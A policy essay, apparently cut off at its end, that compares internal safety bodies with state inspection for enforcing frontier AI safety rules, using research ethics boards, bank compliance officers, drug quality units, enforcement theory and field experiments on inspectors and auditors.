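# Mandated self-governance and direct state inspection of frontier AI developers

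## Two ways of enforcing safety rules

A few companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and legislatures have begun to write safety rules for them. Legislatures must also decide who will enforce those rules from day to day. They can require each company to police itself, through a committee or an officer with duties set by law, or they can send government inspectors.

Under mandated self-governance, the state sets duties by law and the regulated organisation's own committees, officers or units (internal safety bodies) enforce them. Under direct inspection, state employees examine the organisation's premises, records, staff or products, and can impose consequences for what they find.

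Banks are subject to supervision, a continuous form of direct inspection. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills says supervision has two elements: supervisors get non-public information without having to open an investigation, and they have discretion over when and how to act on it. They can read internal risk assessments, interview employees at any level and sit in on meetings. They can respond with anything from informal advice to a delay of a product launch. For AI, Wills proposes a statute that would forbid training a model above some threshold of computing power unless the developer submits to supervision.

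Both regimes have existed for decades. American universities, banks and drug makers have long run internal enforcement bodies under federal law, with some oversight by federal inspectors, and they provide the longest record of how such bodies behave.

### Frontier developers and safety frameworks

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. The definition says "could" because nobody can reliably predict which models will be dangerous, so it has to cover models before anyone has tested them. The paper suggests using the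 amount of computing power used in training as a first proxy, and concedes that its definition is too imprecise for regulation. Lawmakers need a threshold that a company can tell it has crossed, so a frontier developer, in the legal sense, is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models as measured by computing power, revenue or spending.

A safety framework is a developer's written policy on which AI risks it tests for, what safeguards it applies and who decides. A company can adopt one voluntarily, or a statute can require it to have one and follow it. Under a statute, the framework becomes legally binding, though the company still writes it. Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, called industry self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. They also considered a supervisory authority with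 the power to punish, and licences for deploying or even developing frontier models.

### Five tasks

Enforcing a safety rule involves five jobs. The first is to write the detailed rule, because a statute that requires "adequate safeguards" leaves open what counts as adequate. The others are to check whether practice matches the rule, report the result to someone who can act on it, decide whether the work may go on, and punish violations.

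Different people can hold each job, so more than two regimes are possible. A company may choose and pay an outside checker (a hired auditor), or the state may choose one for it (an assigned evaluator). The same firm could do the same tests in either role.

| Task | Voluntary self-regulation | Mandated self-governance | Hired auditor | Assigned evaluator | Direct inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
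| Writing the detailed rule | Company | Company, within its legal duties | State, standards body or company | State or standards body | State |
| Checking | Company staff | Internal safety body | Outside firm of the company's choice | Outside firm of the state's choice | State employees |
| Reporting | Company, if it wishes | Internal safety body, to management and sometimes to the state | Auditor, usually to the company first | Evaluator, to the state | Inspectors, to their agency |
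| Deciding whether work may go on | Management | Internal safety body or management | Management, unless the law demands a clean report | State, on the evaluator's report | State |
| Punishing | Management, customers or investors | State, often for a breakdown of the internal system | State, or the auditor by withholding a certificate | State | State |

The state can punish violations under every regime in the table except voluntary self-regulation, so the legal regimes differ mainly in who sees the evidence first. Under mandated self-governance, the state mostly learns of violations from people the company pays, and economists have formally modeled how that dependence affects deterrence.

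### Research ethics committees

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on human beings before it begins. The rules (45 CFR 46) cover research that a participating federal agency conducts, funds or otherwise regulates.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) requires a research institution with federal support to first give the government a written assurance that it will comply. Its review board must have at least five members, including at least one whose main concerns are scientific, one whose main concerns are nonscientific, and one with no personal or close-family tie to the institution. A member with a conflicting interest in a study may answer the board's questions about it but may not take part in the review.

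A researcher then submits a plan. Under the ordinary procedure, a majority of the board's members must be present, including a nonscientist, and a majority of those present must approve the plan. The board must find, among other things, that the study minimises risks to its subjects, that the remaining risks are reasonable relative to the expected benefits, that subjects are selected fairly, and that the researcher will seek informed consent. It can approve the plan, require changes or reject it, and it must give written reasons for a rejection. A federally supported study that needs review cannot start until the institution has certified the board's approval.

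The institution's officials may block a study that the board has approved, but they may not approve one that the board has refused. The board's veto is about as strong as an internal veto gets, and it is the feature most worth copying in a company's safety committee. The safeguard is weaker for minimal-risk research and minor changes, which the chair or a single experienced member can approve through an expedited procedure but only the full board can refuse.

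After approving a study, the board reviews it at least once a year, unless the study went through expedited review or has only data analysis or routine clinical follow-up left. Members can observe the research or send someone else to, and can suspend a study that departs from their conditions or has caused unexpected serious harm. The institution must have procedures for promptly reporting suspensions, unanticipated risks and serious or continuing noncompliance to the government. It keeps minutes with vote counts, and federal representatives may inspect and copy them.

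When the board weighs a study's risks, it is supposed to leave out the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge the study produces. A committee at an AI developer with the same limit could consider harm to the people who take part in a test, but it would have to ignore most of what makes frontier models worrying.

Two federal offices, the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), oversee the boards. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the FDA's sanctions range from lesser administrative actions to disqualifying a board or a whole institution. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by the congressional audit office, counted about 2,300 boards in the country. OHRP aimed to conduct three or four routine inspections a year, and the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between fiscal 2010 and 2021. If these were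 spread evenly, each board would be inspected about once every seventeen years. Ethics committees therefore formally combine mandated self-governance with direct state inspection, but very little inspection takes place.

The review committee is also no longer always internal. According to GAO, independent boards, which are separate from the institutions that conduct or sponsor research, reviewed 25 percent of investigational drug research in 2012 and 48 percent in 2021. When the sponsor chooses and pays the board, the arrangement is closer to hiring an auditor than to self-governance.

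### Compliance officers in banks

American banks must look for money laundering by their customers. Under the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA), each bank runs a compliance program. Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) rules require the program to be in writing and the board of directors to approve it, with the approval recorded in the minutes. FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, the manual that federal bank examiners share, lists four required parts: internal controls, independent testing, a designated compliance officer and staff training.

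The board of directors appoints the officer, but examiners also want to see that the officer has authority, independence, competence and resources. The FFIEC manual lists signs to look for, such as whether senior managers ask for the officer's view before the bank enters a new market, and whether the officer can report to the board without going through the business units. These signs require judgment, but an examiner can check them against emails, minutes and staffing tables.

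The officer mainly produces suspicious activity reports. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, a bank must file one when a transaction involves at least $5,000 and the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the money is illegal in origin, that the transaction is designed to evade the Act, or that it has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank must send the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, within 30 days of detection, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect. In urgent cases it must also telephone a law enforcement agency immediately. Nobody at the bank may tell the customer about the report, and the customer cannot successfully sue over it.

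Someone other than the officer then tests the program. The tester can be the internal audit department, an outside firm or, in a small bank, an employee from another function. Testers should report directly to the board or to a committee of mostly outside directors. The FFIEC manual sets no fixed interval for testing but gives 12 to 18 months as an example. Testers keep their working papers for the examiners, who check both the testing and the program. The examiners are the state inspectors in this arrangement and come from the FDIC, the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency or the National Credit Union Administration, depending on the bank.

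For AI, the comparison only partly holds. A compliance officer mostly reports on customers, whose wrongdoing the bank has limited reason to cover up. That resembles an AI company reporting a user who asks for help with a weapon. An officer who had to report that the company itself had skipped a safety test would be in a much harder position. These rules also don't give the officer power to stop a new product that the bank's management wants, whereas the ethics committee has a formal veto.

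Proposed rules would shift the balance from examiner to officer. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes a rule, proposed in April, under which examiners and auditors are not to substitute their own subjective judgement for a bank's reasonably designed program. If a bank has set up its program properly, the agencies would generally take significant action only over a significant or systemic failure to carry it out. The Federal Reserve proposed a matching rule in July, and *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Morrison Foerster, still described both as proposals in late October. If they become final, banks will keep the same four-part program but have considerably more freedom to govern themselves within it.

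### Quality units and Qualified Persons

In an American drug factory, the internal safety body is the quality control unit. *Responsibilities of quality control unit*, section 211.22 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, gives it authority to approve or reject every component, container, label and finished product, and any procedure that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Its staff review production records and make sure any errors have been fully investigated. The unit must have adequate laboratories and follow written procedures. It must also approve or reject drugs that another company makes under contract.

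The section's four short paragraphs don't cover who appoints the head of the unit, whom that person answers to, or what happens when the factory manager disagrees. Compared with the rules for ethics committees, the section gives the unit a lot of power but includes almost nothing about its independence.

European law gives the same power to a named individual. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person available. According to PharmTech's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations*, the national medicines authority must register or approve that person, who needs practical experience in testing medicines. Before a batch goes on sale, the Qualified Person certifies in a register that the factory has made and checked it according to the law and the product's authorisation,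 and can stop the batch by declining to sign. An imported batch generally needs a full analysis inside the EU before certification.

Government inspectors check both systems. FDA investigators inspect American drug factories and their records, including those of the quality unit. In Europe, national authorities carry out the inspections, and a directive of the European Parliament and Council requires manufacturers to keep the Qualified Person's register available to them for at least five years. An inspector who doubts a batch can therefore find out who certified it and when. New legislation will soon replace the directive. The European Parliament approved it in November 2026, as Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) reported. The reform keeps the Qualified Person but moves the conditions for qualifying to an annex, according to the trade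 article *EU Reaches Landmark on Reform of Pharmaceutical Legislation*.

Batches suit this kind of control because they are discrete, a laboratory can test them against a specification, and the manufacturer loses one batch if it is held back. AI developers release models less often, a release is far more expensive to reverse, and nobody has a comparably settled specification to test a model against.

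### Quality, capture and drift

Comparing the quality of enforcement under the two regimes requires knowing how many of the existing violations each one detects, how many of those get corrected, and how many false alarms it raises. The detection rate is the number of violations found divided by the number present, and the number present is hard to know. A factory with no recorded violations may be clean, or its inspector may not have looked carefully.

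One remedy is to plant violations. For example, a researcher can send a committee a fictitious proposal with known faults and count how many the members catch. Another is the back-check, in which a second inspector examines the same site. Suppose the first inspector finds 12 faults, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. If the two worked independently and all faults were equally easy to spot, the site has about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 faults, and the first inspector caught 60 percent of them. In practice, some faults are easier to spot than others, and two inspectors with the same training tend to miss the same ones, so the estimate of 20 is probably too low and the 60 percent too high.

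Regulators have mostly measured compliance, which is easier to measure than effectiveness. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Office for Human Research Protections and the FDA check whether research ethics committees follow the regulations but have never assessed how well the committees protect people, partly because validated measures are lacking. GAO suggested they consider approaches including mock proposals and peer audits.

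An enforcer is captured when its judgement bends towards the interests of those it is meant to check. Bribery is the crude form of capture, but Wills describes a weaker one, in which supervisors become too deferential to the industry, and sees the most risk where companies can pay much higher salaries than the state. The company already pays the members of an internal safety body, so they face this pressure even without the prospect of a job offer. To measure capture, one has to distinguish it from incompetence, which produces errors in both directions rather than mostly in the company's favour. The cleanest test is to give the same case to checkers who differ only in who chose or pays them, and compare their verdicts.

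Drift is the gradual slide of practice away from a written rule or its purpose, without an open decision to abandon it. FinCEN's proposed rule is not drift, because the agency published it and asked for comments. The FDA's inspections of ethics committees look more like drift. When the agency reviewed its inspections after the GAO report, it found that independent boards were handling about half of the clinical research it regulates but made up less than 5 percent of the boards it had selected for inspection in fiscal 2023 and 2024. Much of the research had moved to independent boards, but the FDA had largely kept inspecting the others. The agency has since said it will visit each independent board at least once every five years.

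Measuring drift requires comparing a body's decisions over time, either by giving it the same test case some years apart or by keeping a running count of waivers, exceptions and expedited approvals. Inspectors can also drift towards severity, and Wills lists the steady widening of a supervisor's remit among the dangers. Drift is harder to detect under safety frameworks because the company writes the rules it follows. If its practice slips and it then revises the framework to match, a check against the current text will show full compliance, so the earlier versions are needed to see how far the company has moved.

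## What theory predicts about deterrence, capture and drift

### The deterrence condition

Economists usually start with a company that weighs a violation like any other investment. Call the gain from the violation *g*, the chance that the state catches it *p*, and the penalty *F*. The company complies when

*p* × *F* > *g*.

Suppose skipping a safety test saves a company $2 million and the fine is $10 million. To deter the company, the state has to catch more than one violation in five. If it catches only one in ten, the expected fine is $1 million and the company skips the test.

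A legislature can raise *F* by changing a number, but no company can pay more than it owns, and frontier AI statutes cap their fines. Deterrence therefore depends largely on the chance of detection. The FDA visits each research ethics committee about once every seventeen years. If such visits were the only way the state learned of violations, and each uncovered only that year's violations, the penalty would have to be more than seventeen times the gain to deter a violation.

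*p* is the product of the chance that someone looks, the chance that they find the violation, and the chance that the state hears about it. If state inspectors visit a quarter of all sites each year, find half of the violations there and report all of them, *p* is 0.25 × 0.5 × 1, or 12.5 percent, which is too low to deter the company in the example. An internal safety body is on site all year and might find 80 percent of violations. If it reports a share *r* of its findings to the state, *p* is 0.8 × *r*. It outperforms the inspectors once *r* exceeds about one sixth, and it deters the violation once *r* exceeds one quarter. Self-governance can therefore work even if the company withholds most of the findings, but it deters nothing if the company withholds them all. Much of the debate over the two regimes is about how large *r* is.

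False alarms also weaken deterrence. Polinsky and Shavell's survey of enforcement theory, *Public Enforcement of Law* (1998), includes mistakes among the complications it covers. If the state fines compliant companies with probability *q*, compliance no longer fully protects a company, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *g*. If *q* is 5 percent, the state in the example has to catch more than a quarter of violations instead of more than a fifth.

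Some companies break rules without weighing the likely penalty against the gain. An OECD paper on compliance (1993) lists failure to understand the rules first among the sources of non-compliance. A larger fine does little to deter violations by a company that has misread the rule.

### Discounts for self-reporting

The state can also obtain information by reducing penalties for people who report their own violations. Kaplow and Shavell (1994) added this option to the standard model in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* and found that it saves enforcement resources, because the state doesn't have to detect people who report themselves. It also reduces risk, because those people face a certain penalty instead of an uncertain one.

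Suppose 300 of 1,000 plants are in violation. The state inspects 200 plants at random, always detects violations, and fines each violator it catches $10 million, so a violator's expected fine is $2 million. Now the state offers a reduced fine of just under $2 million to any plant that confesses. All 300 violators do better by confessing, and violating costs almost as much as before, so deterrence barely changes. To inspect the 700 remaining plants at the same 20 percent rate, the state needs 140 inspections instead of 200.

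The discount stops working if the state then cuts inspections much further. At a 5 percent inspection rate, a plant that stays silent expects to pay $500,000, so no plant will pay nearly $2 million to confess. The discount also works only if the company knows about its violations, and the company has a reason not to look for them if everything its staff uncover leads to a fine.

Publicity, as well as money, can discourage a company from reporting its own problems. In *Enforced Self-Regulation*, the criminologist Braithwaite (1982) describes how the drug company SmithKline found contaminants in two of its nasal sprays in 1979, notified the FDA and recalled 1.2 million bottles. Its executives told him they were terribly discouraged when a government press release gave the impression that the FDA had found the problem and forced the recall.

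### Enforced self-regulation and the pyramid

Braithwaite's article is the classic case for mandated self-governance. He drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty transnational companies, and thought that company inspectors were better placed to find problems. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug company, headquarters sent about three inspectors twice a year, unannounced, for over a week each time, which adds up to at least 30 inspector-days a year. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date.

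Company inspectors also got better answers. One executive told Braithwaite that staff had instructions to answer only what FDA inspectors asked, whereas the company's own compliance staff could ask anyone anything. At another company, a quality manager suspected that laboratory staff who got a reading of 80 percent strength would assume an error and write down 100, so the manager slipped understrength samples into the tests to see who caught them. Government inspectors had no legal authority to do this.

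Companies may be more able than the state to police their own conduct, but they are not necessarily more willing. Braithwaite thought a voluntary program would stop violations that cost the company money, and some that cost it nothing, but would commonly fail where compliance was more expensive. His proposal was meant to keep the advantage of inside access while making companies willing to enforce the rules. Each company writes its own rules, and a state agency approves them or sends them back after hearing from citizens' groups and other interested parties. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. An internal compliance group enforces them, and state inspectors mainly audit that group for independence and toughness, with occasional spot inspections of the plants. If management overrules the group or leaves a violation uncorrected, the compliance director must tell the agency, and failing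 to do so is a crime.

Braithwaite also makes an economic argument for writing rules company by company. He cites a formal result by Viscusi and Zeckhauser that as a standard gets stricter, the cost of complying rises steeply while the expected penalty for ignoring it stays about the same. Companies that still comply do better, but more companies stop complying, and past some point a stricter standard lowers overall performance. That point differs between companies, so a single standard will be too strict for some and too lax for others.

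The proposal creates a lot of rules for the agency to approve. Braithwaite answered this concern with the example of American coal mines, which already wrote their own plans for roof support, dust and ventilation. Officials could approve most of these with a couple of person-days of work. For dust, however, about 90 percent of the submissions were agency questionnaires that the company had filled in. The example shows that approval can take little work, but it also suggests that most companies will fill in the agency's form even when they could tailor their own rules.

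Ayres and Braithwaite reworked the proposal in their 1992 book, *Responsive Regulation*, and placed it within an "enforcement pyramid". The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If the company doesn't cooperate, the regulator moves up to warning letters, then civil fines, criminal charges, and finally suspension or loss of licence. It moves back down when the company cooperates. A companion pyramid ranks whole regimes, with self-regulation at the bottom, enforced self-regulation above it, and rules written and punished by the state at the top. Most cases should end near the base because both sides know the regulator can escalate.

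On this view, direct inspection makes self-governance work. The regulator still has to notice when a company has stopped cooperating, and it needs penalties between sending a warning letter and shutting the company down. Without them, the company can safely ignore many warnings.

### When the state should require a plan

Deterrence theory assumes that a company responds to expected penalties, and leaves out the company's internal workings. Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe a newer approach, management-based regulation, in which the state directs organisations to regulate themselves and oversees how well they do it.

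In 2003, the political scientists Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out when mandated self-governance makes sense. If companies are much alike, the state can require them all to install the same equipment. If it can measure the outcome, it can set a target and let each company choose how to meet it. Where companies differ and outcomes are hard to measure, neither approach works well, and the state does better to require each company to analyse its own hazards, write procedures for them and check that staff follow the procedures. Food safety is a standard example, because a processor can plan for contamination at each step more easily than an inspector can test every product for every microbe.

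AI seems to fit the description, as Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They consider fixed regulatory barriers unrealistic for AI and propose a management-based approach instead.

A state that wants a plan because it can't measure how dangerous a product is will also struggle to tell a safety process that reduces the danger from one that only produces good documents. Its inspectors will tend to check what they can see, such as whether the plan exists, who signed it and how many employees took the training. Planted faults avoid part of this problem. The quality manager used weak samples to test the laboratory staff without measuring how many patients a weak drug would harm, but the method works only for faults that somebody already knows how to make.

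### Who can buy the checker's silence

The share of findings that reaches the state depends on how much a developer would gain from keeping them hidden. Tirole's 1985 working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* models an organisation with a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The agent has information that the principal wants, and the supervisor sometimes finds hard evidence of it. The supervisor can't forge evidence but can hide it and claim to have found nothing. The agent will therefore pay the supervisor to stay silent, up to the amount that disclosure would cost the agent. Tirole concluded that collusion between the supervisor and the agent can considerably reduce both the supervisor's effort and the information passed on to the principal.

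In a simplified regulatory version, the state is the principal and the company is the agent. Facing a $10 million fine, the company would give up to $10 million to keep a finding quiet. Part of that value gets lost on the way, because bribes are risky and favours are worth less than cash. If a fraction *k* arrives, the supervisor reports honestly when

*R* > *k* × *F*,

where *R* is what the supervisor gains by reporting or loses by staying silent. With *k* at 0.2, *R* has to exceed $2 million. If the state then doubles the fine to $20 million, *R* has to exceed $4 million. A supervisor with $3 million at stake reports under the smaller fine and keeps quiet under the larger one. A bigger fine always helps in the simple deterrence condition, but here it also raises the price of silence.

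For an internal officer, *k* is high because the firm can legally reward the officer through salary, bonuses and promotion. Braithwaite conceded that no rule could guarantee independence, since managers who lost control of the compliance budget could still refuse travel, assign bad offices or reshuffle staff. Making it a crime for the officer to stay silent raises *R*, but only in proportion to the chance that the state later finds the suppressed report, so this penalty's effect also depends on inspectors.

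Braithwaite nevertheless thought the danger was overstated. In the drug companies he studied, compliance staff gained prestige and promotion by finding problems, and they often won disputes with executives who put profit ahead of safety. At some firms only the president could overrule the quality director, and had to do so in writing. Braithwaite argued that no sensible president would take that risk for one batch. His argument is persuasive for drug batches, where a defect angers customers and brings lawsuits, and destroying the batch costs little. It is much less persuasive for a frontier model, where holding back a release could cost the company a large part of its revenue.

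When a company hires its own auditor, the side payment is next year's contract. A strict auditor loses the client and perhaps others who hear about it. A reputation for strictness is worth money only if the people who choose auditors want strict ones. An assigned auditor doesn't depend on the company for the next job. An experiment in Gujarat, India, tested the change from hired to assigned auditors in environmental auditing.

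State inspectors are the hardest to pay off. Paying them cash is a crime, and a job offer comes late and may not come at all. But *R* is often low as well, because inspectors usually earn the same salary whether they find anything or not. Their agency can also discourage them from being tough on industry. In Braithwaite's experience of regulatory agencies, anti-business firebrands tended to stay in junior posts while officials who got on with industry rose to the top. Industry can also influence the rules. An official of the British drug makers' association told him that many British government regulations had come out of the association's offices.

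A company can also pay a supervisor to stop monitoring before there is anything to hide. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and showed that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is likely to produce information cheaply. Testing an AI model for dangerous abilities can be slow and inconclusive, so an agreement not to look too hard is a real possibility. It would also be difficult to prove, because there would be no suppressed report to find.

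### How practice slides without a decision

Supervisors in Tirole's model know the truth and hide it, whereas the sociologist Diane Vaughan described people who no longer recognised it. Her book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines how NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986, when a seal in a booster rocket failed and seven astronauts died. Hot gas had damaged such seals on earlier flights. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, found reasons to think the next flight would be safe and accepted the damage as a tolerable risk. They then judged later damage against the level they had already accepted.

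Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She found that the engineers had largely followed the rules, held the required reviews and obtained the signatures. A larger fine would have done little to deter them, because they didn't believe they were violating anything. An outsider has a better chance of noticing the drift because they haven't got used to each small step. Supervisors who sit in on a company's meetings for years may lose this advantage as they come to share its idea of what is normal.

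Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, showed that the standard itself can move, whereas in Vaughan's case practice moved away from the standard. American employment discrimination law was vague about what employers had to do. Employers responded with visible structures such as anti-discrimination policies and grievance procedures, which personnel managers and lawyers spread from firm to firm. Judges then began to treat the presence of these structures as evidence that the employer had obeyed the law. In 2011 Edelman and four colleagues published an analysis of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, which found that this deference had grown over time. Judges were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs had little clout, and when they had to rule on features of an organisation that they could not observe directly. Coglianese and Lazer recommend leaving the planning to companies in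 similar circumstances, when outcomes are hard to observe.

Krawiec (2003), in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance*, drew the harshest conclusion, arguing that internal compliance structures may largely be window dressing. In many areas of American law, an organisation can reduce or escape liability by showing that it has an "effective" structure of this kind. Krawiec found little evidence that these structures reduce misconduct and growing evidence that they don't. Suppose a real compliance program costs $5 million, a cosmetic one costs $1 million, and a court that can't tell them apart takes $3 million off the company's expected liability for either. The company spends $1 million on the cosmetic program, and its reduced liability weakens deterrence.

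### Does self-policing need a threat behind it?

Braithwaite and Krawiec can both be right if companies take self-policing seriously only under certain conditions. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, looked for those conditions in data on American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Some facilities had publicly committed to police themselves under a federal program that reduced penalties for companies that found, disclosed and fixed their own violations. Short and Toffel examined which of these facilities later improved their compliance practices and results.

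Facilities were more likely to follow through on their commitments when regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance history were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace traditional deterrence.

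The result supports the claim that self-policing needs state oversight, although surveillance helped and explicit threats apparently didn't. But the study was not an experiment, and regulators tend to threaten facilities they already distrust, so some of the apparent harm from threats may reflect the kind of company that receives them. The finding about poor compliers is more awkward for lawmakers, because those are the companies they most need enforcement to work on.

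### Where the predictions part

The theories give different answers about what happens when a state changes one feature of a regime and leaves the rest alone.

| Change | Simple deterrence | Tirole's model | Normalisation of deviance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state doubles the fine | Violations fall | Violations may rise, if silence becomes worth more than the checker has at stake | Little changes, because staff don't think they are violating anything |
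| The state, not the company, chooses and pays the checker | Violations fall if more findings reach the state | Reports become stricter | Little changes if the new checkers share the old ones' idea of normal |
| Rules and incentives stay the same for ten years | Compliance stays the same | Reporting stays the same | Practice slides, even among honest staff |

Braithwaite and Krawiec disagree about what happens when a company enlarges its compliance department. Braithwaite's account implies that the company will find more violations and managers will correct more of them, provided that the state audits the department. Krawiec's account implies more paperwork and about the same amount of misconduct. Counting compliance staff can't settle the disagreement, since both expect the number to rise.

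The enforcement pyramid and Short and Toffel's results also imply different responses to a company that has already broken its promises. Under the pyramid, the regulator escalates until the company cooperates, then lets it go back to policing itself. But the results suggest that a promise made under threat by a company with a bad record is the least likely to be kept. If so, the inspectors should stay.

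## Field experiments with inspectors and auditors

Short and Toffel could not fully separate the effect of a threat from the kind of company that receives one. Inspections raise the same problem, because inspectors go where they expect trouble. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) that the pollution agency in the Indian state of Gujarat visits half of its plants less than once a year but may visit those it expects to be dirtiest ten times a year. A simple comparison of the two groups would therefore show more pollution at the plants inspected more often.

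Comparing a site before and after a visit can mislead in the other direction. If a run of accidents prompts the inspection, the next year will probably be better anyway, because a very bad year is partly bad luck. Choosing sites by lottery solves both problems. The visited and unvisited sites then start out alike on average, so a later difference too large to be chance must come from the visit.

### Safety inspections at American workplaces

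The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has jurisdiction over about 8 million workplaces. Even with help from state agencies, it can visit fewer than 1 percent of them, according to the blog Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024). California's state agency chose some of its inspections at random, which gave researchers a natural experiment. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 workplaces picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. According to the US Department of Labor's review, the study compared changes over time in the two groups, so lasting differences between workplaces would not distort the result.

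Levine (2012) told a committee of Congress that the inspected firms had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no effect on employment, wages, sales, credit ratings or firm survival. With about 400 firms in each group, they could have missed a small effect, but the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that inspections ruin businesses.

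The study's main weakness is its sample. Harvard D3's summary (2012) describes the firms as single-plant companies, and a large corporation with its own safety department might respond differently. Compensation costs are also an imperfect measure of safety, since an employer can lower them by discouraging claims.

The same three researchers later studied a federal program, OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting. It selected workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, and OSHA assigned some of the inspections among them at random. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) found that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, again a fall of 9 percent. Without an inspection, a typical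 workplace in the program would therefore have had about 27 serious injuries in that time.

Johnson and colleagues then used machine learning to estimate which workplaces OSHA should have inspected. Choosing the workplaces where a visit would prevent the most injuries could have prevented up to twice as many injuries as OSHA's actual inspections did. Choosing those where the most injuries were likely to happen would have done nearly as well, which is useful for an agency because injuries are easier to predict than a particular employer's reaction to an inspector. These gains are forecasts, though, and nobody has yet tested the improved program against the old one. The online appendix also examines whether the reported injury rates are valid and whether results from the randomised workplaces apply to others.

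### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced environmental audits in 1996 because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants with high pollution potential had to hire and pay an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Some AI laws also rely on auditors hired by the companies they audit.

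The system had strong formal safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, each team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and the board could decertify an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. But the plants that disclosed a price paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were evidently skipping measurements. The board considered the reports too unreliable to use and gave them only a cursory review.

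For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to test an alternative over two years. They included all 473 plants subject to these audits in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions, and used a lottery to put 233 under the new rules and leave 240 under the old ones.

| Part of the reform | Old rules | New rules | Intended effect |
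|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random | The plant can't shop for a lenient auditor |
| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it negotiated | A central pool paid a fixed 45,000 rupees | Pay covers the work and doesn't depend on the result |
| Back-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges repeated 20 percent of readings, unannounced | A false reading may come to light |
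| Incentive pay, second year only | None | Between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on accuracy | An accurate auditor earns more |

The back-checkers measured the same pollutants in the same places, typically ten days after the auditor. The back-checkers' colleges could not audit plants in this category, so they weren't competing for the auditors' business. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received the top rate and the least accurate quarter the bottom rate. Average pay stayed at 45,000 rupees.

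#### False reports

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent back-checkers to plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. For particulates, a common air pollutant, the auditors had reported 7 percent of these plants as over the legal limit, while the back-checkers found 59 percent over it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checkers'. Some auditors had apparently made up readings that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they falsely reported 29 percent of readings as compliant.

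Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to roughly one reading in twenty. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant under the new rules. The change therefore can't be explained by better auditors joining the scheme. These auditors knew how to measure pollution and could tell a true reading from an invented one, so the result fits Tirole's account of checkers who hide what they know. It provides little evidence about checkers who have stopped recognising a danger, as Vaughan's engineers had.

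The experiment tested the four parts as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed. It does offer suggestive evidence for two of them, incentive pay and back-checks. When incentive pay began, reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the plants under the new rules and stayed flat at the others. After back-checkers visited plants under the old rules, the auditors concerned became more accurate there. The experiment provides no separate estimate for the change of most interest to lawmakers, taking the choice and payment of the auditor away from the company.

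Duflo and colleagues doubted that the parts of the reform would work well alone. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and still invent the readings, or share the money with the plant. If plants kept choosing their own auditors, back-checks would be a weak deterrent, because auditors with a reputation for leniency would still win business. And an assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the laboratory bill will cut corners at any plant.

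#### Emissions

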